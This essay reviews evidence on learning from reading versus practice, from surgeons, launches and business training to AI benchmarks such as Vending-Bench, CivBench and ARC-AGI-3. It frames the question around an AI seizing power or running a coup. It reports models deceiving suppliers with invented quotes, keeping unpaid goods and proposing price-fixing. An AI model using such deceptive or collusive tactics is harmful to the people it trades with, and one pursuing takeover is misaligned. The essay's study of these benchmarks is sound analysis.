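KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts who took up a new form of bypass surgery. A bypass carries blood around a blocked artery. Surgeons traditionally stop the heart to attach the bypass, but in the late 1990s they began to operate on a beating heart, which takes more dexterity. The study covers 6,516 of these operations between 1999 and 2009 and counts an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital, as about 3% did.

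For each operation, KC and colleagues counted how many of the surgeon's earlier patients had lived and how many had died, and did the same for other surgeons at the same hospital. They estimated how each count affected the odds that the next patient would die. They adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, and for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

Each of a surgeon's earlier patients who survived lowered a later patient's odds of death by about 0.7%, while each who died raised them by about 19%. Surgeons still improved with practice overall, because about 32 patients survived for every one who died. Colleagues' successes made no measurable difference, but each death under a colleague's care lowered the odds by about 3.5%. That last estimate is uncertain, since chance alone would produce one that large about 7% of the time.

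KC and colleagues suggest that people blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on bad decisions, so they put more effort into learning from other people's failures. Their data can't confirm this, because hospital records don't show what surgeons thought about a death.

They also tested whether a surgeon's own failures changed what the surgeon learned from colleagues' failures. In this version of the analysis, each additional death under a colleague's care changed the logarithm of the odds by 0.014 − 0.007*F*, where *F* is the number of the surgeon's own patients who had died. Surgeons who had never lost a patient to this operation got no measurable benefit from a death under a colleague's care. The estimated benefit appeared only once a surgeon had lost three patients. For a surgeon who had lost eight, each death under a colleague's care lowered the odds by about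 4%.

This suggests that other people's failures complement one's own experience. However, *F* also tends to rise with the number of operations a surgeon has done, so it may be practice in general, not failure in particular, that prepares a surgeon to learn from colleagues. The whole study also contains only about 200 deaths.

These surgeons were all board-certified in their specialty and had studied the new procedure extensively before performing it. Their results still improved as they operated, so study had not replaced practice even for them. *Surgical learning curve* (Bishara, 2013) describes a similar finding from keyhole surgery on the heart's mitral valve. The average heart surgeon at one institution needed between 75 and 125 of these operations to master them, and more than one a week to maintain that standard. They needed this much practice even though they had presumably read a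 good deal about the procedure and had years of related experience. But surgery depends on manual skill, so these findings may overstate how much practice someone needs for planning or persuasion.

### Rocket launches

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied the records of 36 organisations in nine countries that made more than 4,600 orbital launch attempts between 1957 and 2004, of which more than 400 failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had failed were less likely to fail later. A year after a launch, they had kept 89% of what they learned from a failure but only 34% of what they learned from a success.

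Madsen and Desai's study, quoted at length in Winnipeg Agilist's blog post *Celebrate Failure Part 1* (2012), found strong evidence that organisations learned from other organisations' failures as well as their own, but no significant learning from anyone's successes. They meant that a failure raised an organisation's chances of succeeding next time by more than a success did, not that an organisation that had just failed was more likely to succeed than one that had just succeeded.

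Desai explains in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) that failure makes people look for causes. When the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulation during a launch in 2002 and still completed its mission, NASA did little to investigate. After the same problem destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven, investigators went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes.

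However, Bennett and Snyder (2017) showed in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* that the study's statistical method is flawed. It can make a company appear to learn from failure even if its rockets fail at random and it learns nothing. When the company's launches are grouped by the number of earlier failures, each group is a run of successes that ends with a failure, because that failure puts the next launch into a new group. (The last group may contain only successes.) Within a group, the failure always comes after the largest number of successes, so a model that holds earlier failures constant will suggest that successes lead to failure. But the company's failure rate isn't rising, so the model offsets this by making earlier failures appear to prevent later ones.

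Bennett and Snyder ran the method on random data, and it often produced strong evidence of learning where there was none. The method also produced strong evidence of learning from real records of US liver transplants, but the effect was only about half as large as when they replaced the real deaths with random ones. They then used a better method, which looks at what happened after a recent death instead of counting all earlier successes and deaths. Across more than 111,000 transplants, they found no direct evidence that hospitals learned from failure. If anything, a death within a day of one transplant made a similar death after the next one more likely.

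Bennett and Snyder list the launch study among those that used the flawed method, though they don't claim to have refuted it. KC and colleagues' finding that surgeons' own failures were harmful is safer, because the flaw makes a person's own failures look helpful. Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos (2020), in *The effect of failure on performance over time*, also found that recent failures harmed performance in heart surgery, though less so in teams whose members had worked together before.

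The flaw matters less for the finding about other organisations' failures, because that count excludes a company's own launches. But the world's total of failed launches can only rise, and rockets improved over the same decades for many other reasons.

It is also unclear whether anyone learned by reading. According to The Space Review, the US Air Force restricted its formal reports on launch failures so tightly that even the manufacturers of the failed equipment couldn't have a copy. *No Firm Is an Island*, a paper on how industries respond to serious failures, points out that outside bodies also draw lessons from a failure and press them on every organisation in the industry. A company might therefore become safer because a government agency demanded it, without studying anyone else's accident. The organisations in the data also had their own launches to learn from, so the results would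 fit either row of the table.

### Small businesses

Business training offers better evidence, because researchers can decide at random who receives it. *Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business in West Africa* (Campos, Frese and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 1,500 small business owners in Lomé, Togo, to three groups of 500. The researchers offered one group a conventional course in accounting, marketing, managing staff and registering a business, and another a course in personal initiative, which taught owners to look for opportunities, set goals, seek feedback and overcome setbacks. The third group received no training. Each course took 36 hours over four weeks, and a trainer then visited each trainee's business for three hours a month over the next four months.

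Over the following two and a half years, the owners in the personal initiative group earned 30% more profit than owners without training. The conventional group earned 11% more, but the margin of error runs from about 3% less to about 25% more, so the conventional course may have had no effect.

Knowledge of good practice doesn't seem to explain the difference. Both courses led owners to adopt almost the same number of standard business practices, and the conventional course did more to improve their record-keeping. But the personal initiative group introduced more new products, and these were more often the owner's own idea and new to the neighbourhood. An owner who only copies successful neighbours may just compete with them, which would limit what anyone can gain from reading about other people's businesses.

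In *Long-Term and Lasting Impacts of Personal Initiative Training on Entrepreneurial Success* (2025), Campos and colleagues followed up with the business owners after seven years. The personal initiative group earned $91 a month more than the untrained group, a gain of 52%. Men gained $148, while women's gain of $39 was too small to distinguish from chance. The conventional course still had no significant effect. Untrained owners were harder to reach, and those the researchers missed had tended to be less successful, so the true gain may be larger.

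The trial compared two courses that teachers delivered in the same way, so it doesn't show that practice works better than book-learning. We also can't draw conclusions from it about first-time founders, because every owner had been in business for at least a year. Men's businesses were typically eight years old and women's were eleven.

Conventional teaching probably does help people like these a little. *Small business training to improve management practices in developing countries* (McKenzie, 2021) combined randomised trials and found that training raised profits and sales by 5% to 10% on average. An earlier post on a World Bank blog put the effect on profits at 10.1%, with a margin of error from 4.1% to 16.1%. The conventional course in Togo therefore did about as well as the average course, and most single trials are too small to detect an effect of that size. *The Effectiveness of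 Management Training Programs* (2023), a review of 44 studies of 68 programmes, also found positive average effects on profits and business survival.

The closest test of reading alone comes from Indonesia. In *Curating Local Knowledge*, Dalton, Rüschenpöhler and colleagues (2021) identified the practices that went with good results among small city shops and described them in a handbook for other shopkeepers. According to *Learning Business Practices from Peers*, an early paper on the trial, shopkeepers who received only the handbook adopted more of the profitable practices, but their businesses did not perform significantly better. If the handbook did not significantly improve results for experienced shopkeepers reading about their own trade in their own city, it is hard to believe that it would turn a novice into a good shopkeeper.

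Other shopkeepers received the handbook together with individual counselling or material about successful role models. Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation that promotes experiments in business policy, cites the combination of the handbook and a documentary about successful people as a sign that owners can learn from their peers without meeting them. Watching a documentary is vicarious experience, not practice, so the handbook may have fallen short because it gave shopkeepers facts without showing how anyone had used them. A model's training data contains both handbooks and an enormous number of stories. But the shopkeepers could also go to their own shops the next morning and try out what they had seen, which a model that had only read could not do.

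### Absorptive capacity

In an influential 1990 paper, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that an organisation's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use depends largely on how much related knowledge it already has. They called this ability *absorptive capacity*. A company that does its own chemical research gets new products from it and also becomes better at understanding what other chemists publish. A company with no chemists could subscribe to chemistry journals and get almost nothing from them.

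If they are right, outside knowledge complements what an organisation already knows. Some of their evidence was indirect. They found that American manufacturers' spending on research tended to respond more strongly to the basic sciences, which are hard for a company to apply, than to the applied ones. Companies might well behave this way if their own research helped them use other people's, but spending doesn't show how much a company learned.

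The theory also leaves open whether the related knowledge has to come from practice. Cohen and Levinthal, drawing on research into how individuals learn, give the example of students who find calculus easier after mastering algebra. Those students have solved many equations but have never used algebra to build anything. By this standard, a model that has read about hundreds of coups has plenty of related knowledge for understanding another. One of the laser physicists Collins interviewed is a less encouraging example, because he noticed which part mattered only after building similar lasers himself.

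If absorptive capacity worked the same way in small businesses, the best-prepared owners should have gained most from training. *Is Personal Initiative Training a Substitute or Complement*, a further paper on the Togo trial, tested this by comparing women owners with different kinds of existing skills and knowledge. It found little evidence that these made the personal initiative course more or less useful. However, the course taught an attitude more than knowledge, so what owners already knew may have mattered less than it would for someone studying accounts of other people's businesses.

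### From people to a model

The evidence from surgeons and Indonesian shopkeepers gives some reason to think that reading mainly complements practice. How much this disadvantages a model that has read a great deal and practised very little depends on how strongly reading and practice are linked.

Suppose skill equals √(*R* × *P*), where *R* is the amount someone has read and *P* is the amount they have practised. Reading and practice are complements here, because each makes the other more valuable. Someone with one unit of each has a skill of 1, and so does someone with 100 units of reading and a hundredth of a unit of practice. So a large enough amount of reading can make up for a shortage of practice, even when the two are complements. It can't make up for having no practice, because skill is then zero however much the person has read.

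Skill could instead depend on whichever is scarcer, reading or practice. Extra reading would then not help a learner who lacked practice. The studies can't show which account is closer to the truth, because they measure the effect of a 36-hour course, a handbook or a few dozen deaths. Nobody has read hundreds of lifetimes' worth of text, so nobody knows whether the benefits of reading level off long before that point. It is also unclear how much relevant practice a model has. It may have practised drafting and persuasion through reinforcement learning, but not seizing a radio station.

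Some human weaknesses probably don't apply to a model. Organisations lost about two-thirds of what they learned from successful launches within a year, and valve surgeons needed to operate every week to keep their skill. A model's weights don't fade between uses, although it may be unable to recall something it has stored. Surgeons may also fail to learn from their own patients' deaths because they want to think well of themselves, a motive that a model doesn't have when it reads about strangers. But it learned from memoirs and official reports whose writers often had that motive, and it may have absorbed their excuses along with their facts.

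The surgeons also seem to have learned from others only within their own hospital. KC and colleagues found that deaths at other hospitals had no significant effect on a surgeon's results. A surgeon can question a colleague at the same hospital and may have met the patient. A model usually has only a written account by someone it can't question, so it is more like a surgeon at another hospital.

Whether that matters depends on why the distant deaths had no effect. If the surgeons never heard about them, a model that reads every published account has an advantage over any surgeon. If they did hear but couldn't use the information without knowing the people and the circumstances, a model may have the same difficulty with most of what it reads. KC and colleagues could not observe which deaths the surgeons knew about.

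## Whether models act on what they know

A model that has drawn the right lesson from everything it has read might still fail to act on it, as people do when they know they should phone an angry customer but keep putting it off. Researchers call this the *knowing-doing gap*, the difference between how often a model states the right action and how often it takes it. A model with a large gap could answer questions about coups as well as a veteran but still make a beginner's mistakes when carrying one out.

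### Buttons with unknown payoffs

Measuring the gap requires a task that shows both what a model works out and what it then does. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a "bandit" task, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The model has 50 presses to earn as much as it can from a row of coloured buttons. Each press pays a random amount, but every button has its own fixed average. If the model always presses the button that has paid best so far, it may never find a better one, but if it keeps trying others, it wastes presses on bad ones.

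A standard method, "upper confidence bound" (UCB), balances the two by scoring each button. In a common version, the score is *m* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *m* is the button's average payout, *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of times that button has been pressed. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose that after 20 presses, the red button has paid an average of 0.5 over ten presses and the blue one 0.3 over two. Red scores about 1.27 and blue about 2.03, so the method chooses blue. An unpressed button gets an infinite bonus, so the method tries every button before it repeats any.

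Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized Google model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the scores and then act on them. Its reasoning picked out the correct button 87% of the time. But it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried, although the method called for a new one. (The paper's introduction puts that figure at 64%, and the percentages may be shares of all decisions or only of those with correct reasoning. On either reading, the model followed its own correct calculation no more than about a quarter of the time.)

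The model's main problem seems to have been that it tried too few buttons. When the researchers made it press every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the UCB algorithm. Without that requirement, it tried only about 65% of the buttons when there were ten and 45% when there were twenty.

The researchers then trained two smaller versions of Gemma2 on the task through reinforcement learning. Both earned more afterwards, and the smallest one also tried more of the buttons. Adding a reward for each new button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. Training also helped in noughts and crosses, where the smallest model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, with 1 meaning a win in every game. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. However, its main results after training measure earnings and exploration, and don't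 repeat the comparison between what the model calculated and what it pressed, so the models may not have improved because they followed their own reasoning more closely.

A model trained only to copy 32,000 games played by UCB did about as well as UCB itself, which also supports the view that records can replace practice. But those records, like the *StarCraft* recordings that AlphaStar copied, contained every choice and every payoff.

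### Reasoning before acting

Gemma2 came out before developers trained most leading models to reason at length before answering. Two 2026 studies suggest that such reasoning helps, though both tested small models.

In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) compared two OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, which answers directly, and GPT-5-mini, which reasons first. The eight questions came from a classic economic problem in which two cafés decide where to open and what to charge, knowing that customers dislike walking. Three of them asked the model to work out something hidden, such as a rival's costs, from what it could observe. For these three, another model judged whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly.

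GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in about 30% of its answers and applied it correctly in none. Singh tried four kinds of extra instruction, such as telling the model to argue against its own conclusions, but the model applied a principle correctly in only one of all 135 answers.

GPT-5-mini did better, identifying the right principle in 37% of answers and applying it correctly in 18.5%. When Singh told it to state its principles, make predictions and then decide, both figures were 25.9%, and he concludes that this closed the gap between them.

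That conclusion is too strong, because a gap can exist even when the totals are equal. Each figure is based on 27 answers, so 25.9% is seven answers. The paper's results still list a gap of 14.8%, or four answers, in this condition. Most likely, four answers stated the right principle but misapplied it, while four others got the right result without stating the principle. The totals also became equal partly because GPT-5-mini identified the right principle less often than before. The number of answers in which it applied the principle correctly rose only from five to seven.

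It is also doubtful that this test measures action. "Applying" a principle meant finishing a calculation, so GPT-4.1-mini may just have been bad at the mathematics. A person who knows that a bridge must carry a certain load but can't do the sums lacks knowledge as well as follow-through.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a gap between what a model believes and what it does. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, move around a nine-by-nine grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used the model's internal activity to estimate what it believed about its position and whether it had the key, and they inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The gap for each move was the difference in value between that move and the best one available, given those estimates.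 If the best move was up, worth 2.0 on average, and the model went left, worth 1.5, the gap was 0.5.

When the researchers forced the model to move without reasoning, the gap averaged 0.467 across 3,194 decisions. After reasoning, it averaged 0.268, a reduction of a little over 40%. The estimates behind these figures are rough. In positions that the researchers had not used to build their method, the method identified the model's exact square only 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after. Their most direct evidence is three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

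Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning to add a sentence saying that its second choice was the right move. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, the added sentence always changed its preference. Even when that probability was 95% or above, the sentence changed its preference in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence did so only 9.6% of the time. So a few words can make this model abandon what it has already worked out. A larger model might resist better, but anyone running a business or a coup often hears bad advice delivered with confidence.

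### An importer with hidden problems

Real managers can rarely apply a known formula, because nobody tells them what has gone wrong. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) simulates this difficulty. The model orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Problems can arise with demand, the supplier, freight prices, the port, product quality and the shipping canal, but the model sees only clues, such as how long ships are waiting to dock. Every week it must write down what it thinks is happening and then place an order. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and arrives the following week, and each missed sale costs $20.

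Deb and Krishnan compared each model with two computer programs. A simple one topped the stock up to a fixed level every week and ignored all the clues. A more sophisticated one used probability theory to interpret the same clues the model saw. They defined skill as

(cost of simple program − cost of model) / (cost of simple program − cost of sophisticated program).

A model scores 0 if it does no better than the simple program and 1 if it matches the sophisticated one. In one run the simple program spent $9,101, the sophisticated one $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Claude's skill score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. The table shows the overall results for 50 simulated half-years per model.

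| Model | Hidden problems it noticed | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models detected nearly all the problems, usually in the week they began. But Grok and DeepSeek then spent more than a program that detected none of them.

The models made opposite mistakes, doing too little in one run and too much in another. In the first, Claude correctly diagnosed a blocked port but stopped ordering by sea because it already had 104 units on the way. Those units were stuck behind the blockage, and it ran out of stock for four weeks. In the second, DeepSeek correctly noticed that the canal had closed. Within two weeks it had fixed its freight price for four weeks, flown goods in and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and customers were buying about 20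 a week. The closure lasted two weeks, but DeepSeek kept paying for storage and freight after it ended.

During long disruptions, each model ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks when it had correctly named a problem. The models ran out less often in the weeks when they missed the problem, probably because, as Deb and Krishnan acknowledge, severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to manage. The costs are better evidence of whether the models acted on what they knew, because both programs faced exactly the same events.

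Some of what Deb and Krishnan measured as a gap between knowing and doing may instead be a lack of the knowledge that practice gives. Claude's and DeepSeek's mistakes both look like those of someone who can name the problem but has never dealt with it. The sophisticated program had the odds of each kind of trouble starting and its typical length, whereas the models had only a general description. An importer with twenty years in the trade would, like the program, have a good idea of how long a port stays blocked.

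The same difficulty may arise when the hidden facts are about other people. *Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* reports that models can correctly infer what others believe or want, yet choose actions that don't fit. For example, a plotter who correctly judges that a colonel is frightened still has to decide whether to reassure him or leave him alone.

### A strategy game with many guides

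*Civilization VI* is a good test of how much reading helps, because players have written many guides to it. Each player builds an empire over 300 turns or more and can win in several ways, including by conquest or by a space programme. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5 against the game's built-in opponents, and gave the models a playbook of more than 200 lines.

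The models won three of 23 games. The playbook advised them to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In eight of the 20 games they lost, they didn't check at all in the last 20 turns, when a check would have revealed the threat.

The models also kept a diary with their plans for the next few turns. Andrews and colleagues took 142 specific commitments from these diaries, such as founding a second city. They gave full credit for each one that a model carried out within ten turns and half credit for partial progress. The three models with enough commitments to analyse scored between 48.2% and 65.8%. Allowing 20 turns instead of ten raised the combined score only from 57.7% to 63.4%, so lateness explained only a small part of the shortfall.

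The models may have had good reason to abandon some plans, such as the arrival of an enemy army. The comparison with people is uncertain, since a person sees the map, the scores and the damaged units at a glance, while the models saw only what they asked for. But the playbook warned them about this and they didn't follow its advice, which counts against the idea that a good enough manual could make up for inexperience.

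Experience of the game does seem to help, even without retraining. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a similar game in which a language model reviews each finished game, works out which decisions led to the result and writes lessons for the next one. On four maps, its fifth game was consistently better than its first. The model's weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from notes about its own mistakes. This suggests that its training data had left something out, although the designers had also written strategic advice into its instructions.

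None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The gap may be smaller in those models, but each study used a different task, so the results can't show whether it has been shrinking. The best evidence about newer models comes from experiments in which they run businesses.

### The office shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by letting it run businesses, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In this experiment, called Project Vend, Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people moved the goods. According to the AI consultancy IntuitionLabs, Claude ran the shop for several weeks and at first lost money, partly because it gave discounts.

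Anthropic's own account describes many of the mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked a range of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

The discounts are the clearest case of the model failing to act on what it knew. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, the model agreed that this was an excellent point and announced that it would stop, but within days it was offering discounts again.

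Later in 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* let AI run a kiosk in its newsroom, with a second AI acting as chief executive. Futurism reports that the system started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Both shops faced more difficult customers than a new corner shop would, because many people in both offices were testing what they could get the AI to do.

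### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs also runs *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation that allows a fairer comparison between models. A model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The model's score is the money in its account at the end of the year.

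By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422. Still, the best score had been rising by about $820 a month. According to Andon Labs, the most successful models stay equally active all year and find good prices by bargaining hard or looking for other suppliers.

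Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of that. But no person earned $63,000 in the simulation. Andon Labs calculated the figure by assuming earnings of $206 a day for 302 days. It also designed the simulation, so its staff knew far more about it than a new shopkeeper would.

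The original Vending-Bench included a human score of $844. IntuitionLabs reports that the best models of 2025 earned thousands of dollars on average in that version. This suggests that models can beat an ordinary person at the task, but the human score comes from a single attempt. The original also had fewer dishonest suppliers and other complications, so the scores don't show how a typical first-timer would do in the current version.

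Claude Fable 5.2 had apparently read about this simulation, but it still finished twelfth. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the model recalled from the original paper that each product has a set price sensitivity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions, and suspected that the people it traded with were fake. It also bargained weakly and ordered in quantities too small to get wholesale prices.

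A model can have read a description of the exact situation it is in and still perform worse than models that show no sign of remembering it. We can't tell whether the memory did any harm, because nobody ran the same model without it, and Fable 5.1 had also done badly. The suspicion was partly justified, since some suppliers in the simulation are dishonest. But a shopkeeper can't work out how many cans to order on Tuesday just from knowing that products have a base level of sales, and the model seems to have made little use of what it remembered.

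The newest models have also become much harder on their suppliers. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged these lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing agreement in every game where several models ran vending machines at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol suggesting a minimum price to its rivals and soon selling below it.

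These tactics can make money in a simulation. In another run, a supplier matched a quote that Opus 5.5 had invented. A real supplier might phone the previous supplier to check, and price-fixing is illegal. An experienced trader would know that other people hear about such tactics, so some of the money these models made may have come from behaviour that would ruin a real business.

The scores also depend on which shop a model runs. *KiranaBench* (2026) simulates an Indian neighbourhood shop, where the model must rely on what staff tell it and deal with suppliers in several languages. Two of the four freely downloadable models tested did worse than they would have by doing nothing. The best of the four averaged 13,683 rupees, against 103,434 for a scripted program, but the program skipped the hardest parts of the job because it could read the stock directly and write in each supplier's own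 language.

### Businesses with real customers

Andon Labs has moved on to larger real businesses, including a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and a café in Stockholm. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, reports that Mona, the AI that manages the café, had made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales (between $4,000 and $5,000). Mona also closed deals with other businesses and lost money on one event held for publicity. That is more initiative than the office shop's manager had shown a year earlier. However, the sales figure doesn't show whether the café made a profit after paying for wages, ingredients and rent. People also do the physical work in such a business, and they may quietly correct the manager's mistakes.

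In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the harder job of inventing a business and making a profit from real customers. Their ideas include recorded calls or keepsakes for families at Christmas, same-day printing of funeral programmes and fast translation. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses on display were losing money. Together they had made 12 sales and lost about $2,700, and ten had sold nothing.

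This looks much worse than the vending results, possibly because the vending simulation leaves out the hardest part of starting a business. Its customers come to the machine on their own, and their demand follows rules the designers wrote. A real founder has to find something strangers want and get them to notice it. Models have read a lot about marketing, but that doesn't seem to have brought these businesses many customers. The results are early, though, and a group of 15 human beginners might not have sold much more.

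### Which mistakes a beginner would make

The mistakes in these shops fall into four groups, and a human first-timer would share some of them more than others.

| Failure | Example from the office shop | Would a human first-timer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor memory | Sending customers to a payment account that didn't exist | Rarely |
| Gullibility | Giving discounts to people who asked for them | Often, though usually not for long |
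| Weak initiative | Failing to pursue $100 for drinks that cost $15 | Sometimes |
| Bad judgment | Buying metal cubes without working out a profitable price | Often |

Of the models' failures, poor memory is the least like a human beginner's. Andon Labs says that models in its simulation misremember prices all the time. Someone running a shop for the first time may forget a price too, but they would normally look it up, and they wouldn't invent a bank account. Deb and Krishnan note that models in the original Vending-Bench lost track of what they were doing over long runs, and not because they had run out of room for text. Andon Labs has since added better tools for notes and reminders, and the best models now work steadily for the whole simulated year. This failure may therefore be partly fixable without practice at running a shop.

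New shopkeepers are often gullible, but they tend to grow warier after a few customers cheat them. Claude, which managed the office shop, kept giving discounts even after it had accepted that they made no sense. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to do what customers asked. If so, inexperience wasn't the cause, and a model could have the same weakness after years in business. The sentence that changed gpt-oss-20b's mind suggests another cause: some models give too much weight to whatever they have just read. Recent models are less easily fooled, and Fable 5.2 seems to have become too suspicious.

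The models showed little initiative in nearly all the studies. Gemma2 avoided new buttons, and the *Civilization* players didn't check on their rivals. In 87% of the runs where freight became very expensive, GPT-5.4 never fixed its freight price, although it mentioned the problem in its notes. A nervous beginner may also place small orders and avoid asking for better prices. But beginners usually have their own savings at stake, and few would ignore an offer of $100 for a six-pack.

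The models most resemble first-timers in their bad judgment. Claude and DeepSeek correctly identified what had gone wrong at the port and the canal but misjudged how strongly to respond, as beginners in many trades do. People learn how strongly to respond by seeing the results when they order too much one month and too little the next. A model can adjust the same way within a single task, and Jin and colleagues' system shows that it can carry written lessons into the next one.

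New shops run by people also often lose money, because the owner must pay for rent, equipment and stock before regular customers arrive. A loss in the first few months therefore doesn't show that a model is a worse shopkeeper than a human beginner. How it loses the money is more informative. A first-time owner could easily buy stock that nobody wants, but would be unlikely to bring back the discounts within days of agreeing that they were a mistake.

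## How models handle situations no text describes

People have written a great deal about running shops, ordering stock and winning at *Civilization VI*, so the models in those tests could have read how to do better. An AI that tried to seize power for itself would also meet situations that no one has written about. Its reading could help there only by teaching it general principles that still apply.

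Researchers can test how a model handles a new situation by inventing one that nobody has described, or by asking the model about events later than its training text.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests and competitions for AI, took the first approach and built 135 small computer games. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and makes one move at a time by pressing one of a few keys or clicking a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to submit a move.

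The designers tried to make games in which prior reading would not help. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and nothing depends on conventions such as green meaning "go". Players need only very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The designers also wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. If one short program could solve two games, they took that as a sign that the two were too similar.

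The foundation invited 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco to try the games. Ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people could solve each one, not necessarily most.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs, because someone who has to try everything is learning little from each try. For each level, the score is

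(*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of moves the model used and *h* is roughly the median number among the people who finished that level. (A model that beats the human figure can earn a small bonus.) Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5.

Suppose people typically need 10 moves for the first level, 20 for the second and 30 for the third. A model uses 10, 40 and 60, and then gets stuck. It earns 1 for the first level, 0.25 for each of the next two and nothing for the last two. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15%, although it finished three of the five levels.

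The foundation also cuts a model off once it has used five times as many moves as people typically need. A model that finished every level just inside that limit would score about 4%, so a score below 1% means the model failed most levels, not just that it was slow.

### From under 1% to 100%

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The table shows some later scores, including several from ARC Prize's *Results*.

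| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release | 0.50% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with its provider's memory features | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* helps explain the early failures. The foundation reviewed 160 recordings of the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. What the models had read sometimes hurt their play, because they mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves testing those games' rules. They also drew wrong conclusions from levels they completed. In one game, Opus 4.7 wrongly treated clicking as a way to teleport its character and still finished the first level, which was forgiving. The second level required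 matching and pushing shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Astra's two scores differ because one set-up preserved more information between moves. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the provider's features, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it gets long. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to this software, or "harness". *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) likewise notes that GPT-6.2 needed such software to reach 100%.

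The software clearly matters, but it gives the model a memory, not advice about the games, and advice seems much less useful. Researchers had earlier designed a harness for Opus 4.6 around three of the public games. When the foundation tried the harness on other public games, it raised the score from 0% to 97.1% on one and left it at 0% on another. Astra scored 99.9% across 55 private games. The human testers also remembered what they had just been thinking, so the set-up with memory is arguably the fairer comparison.

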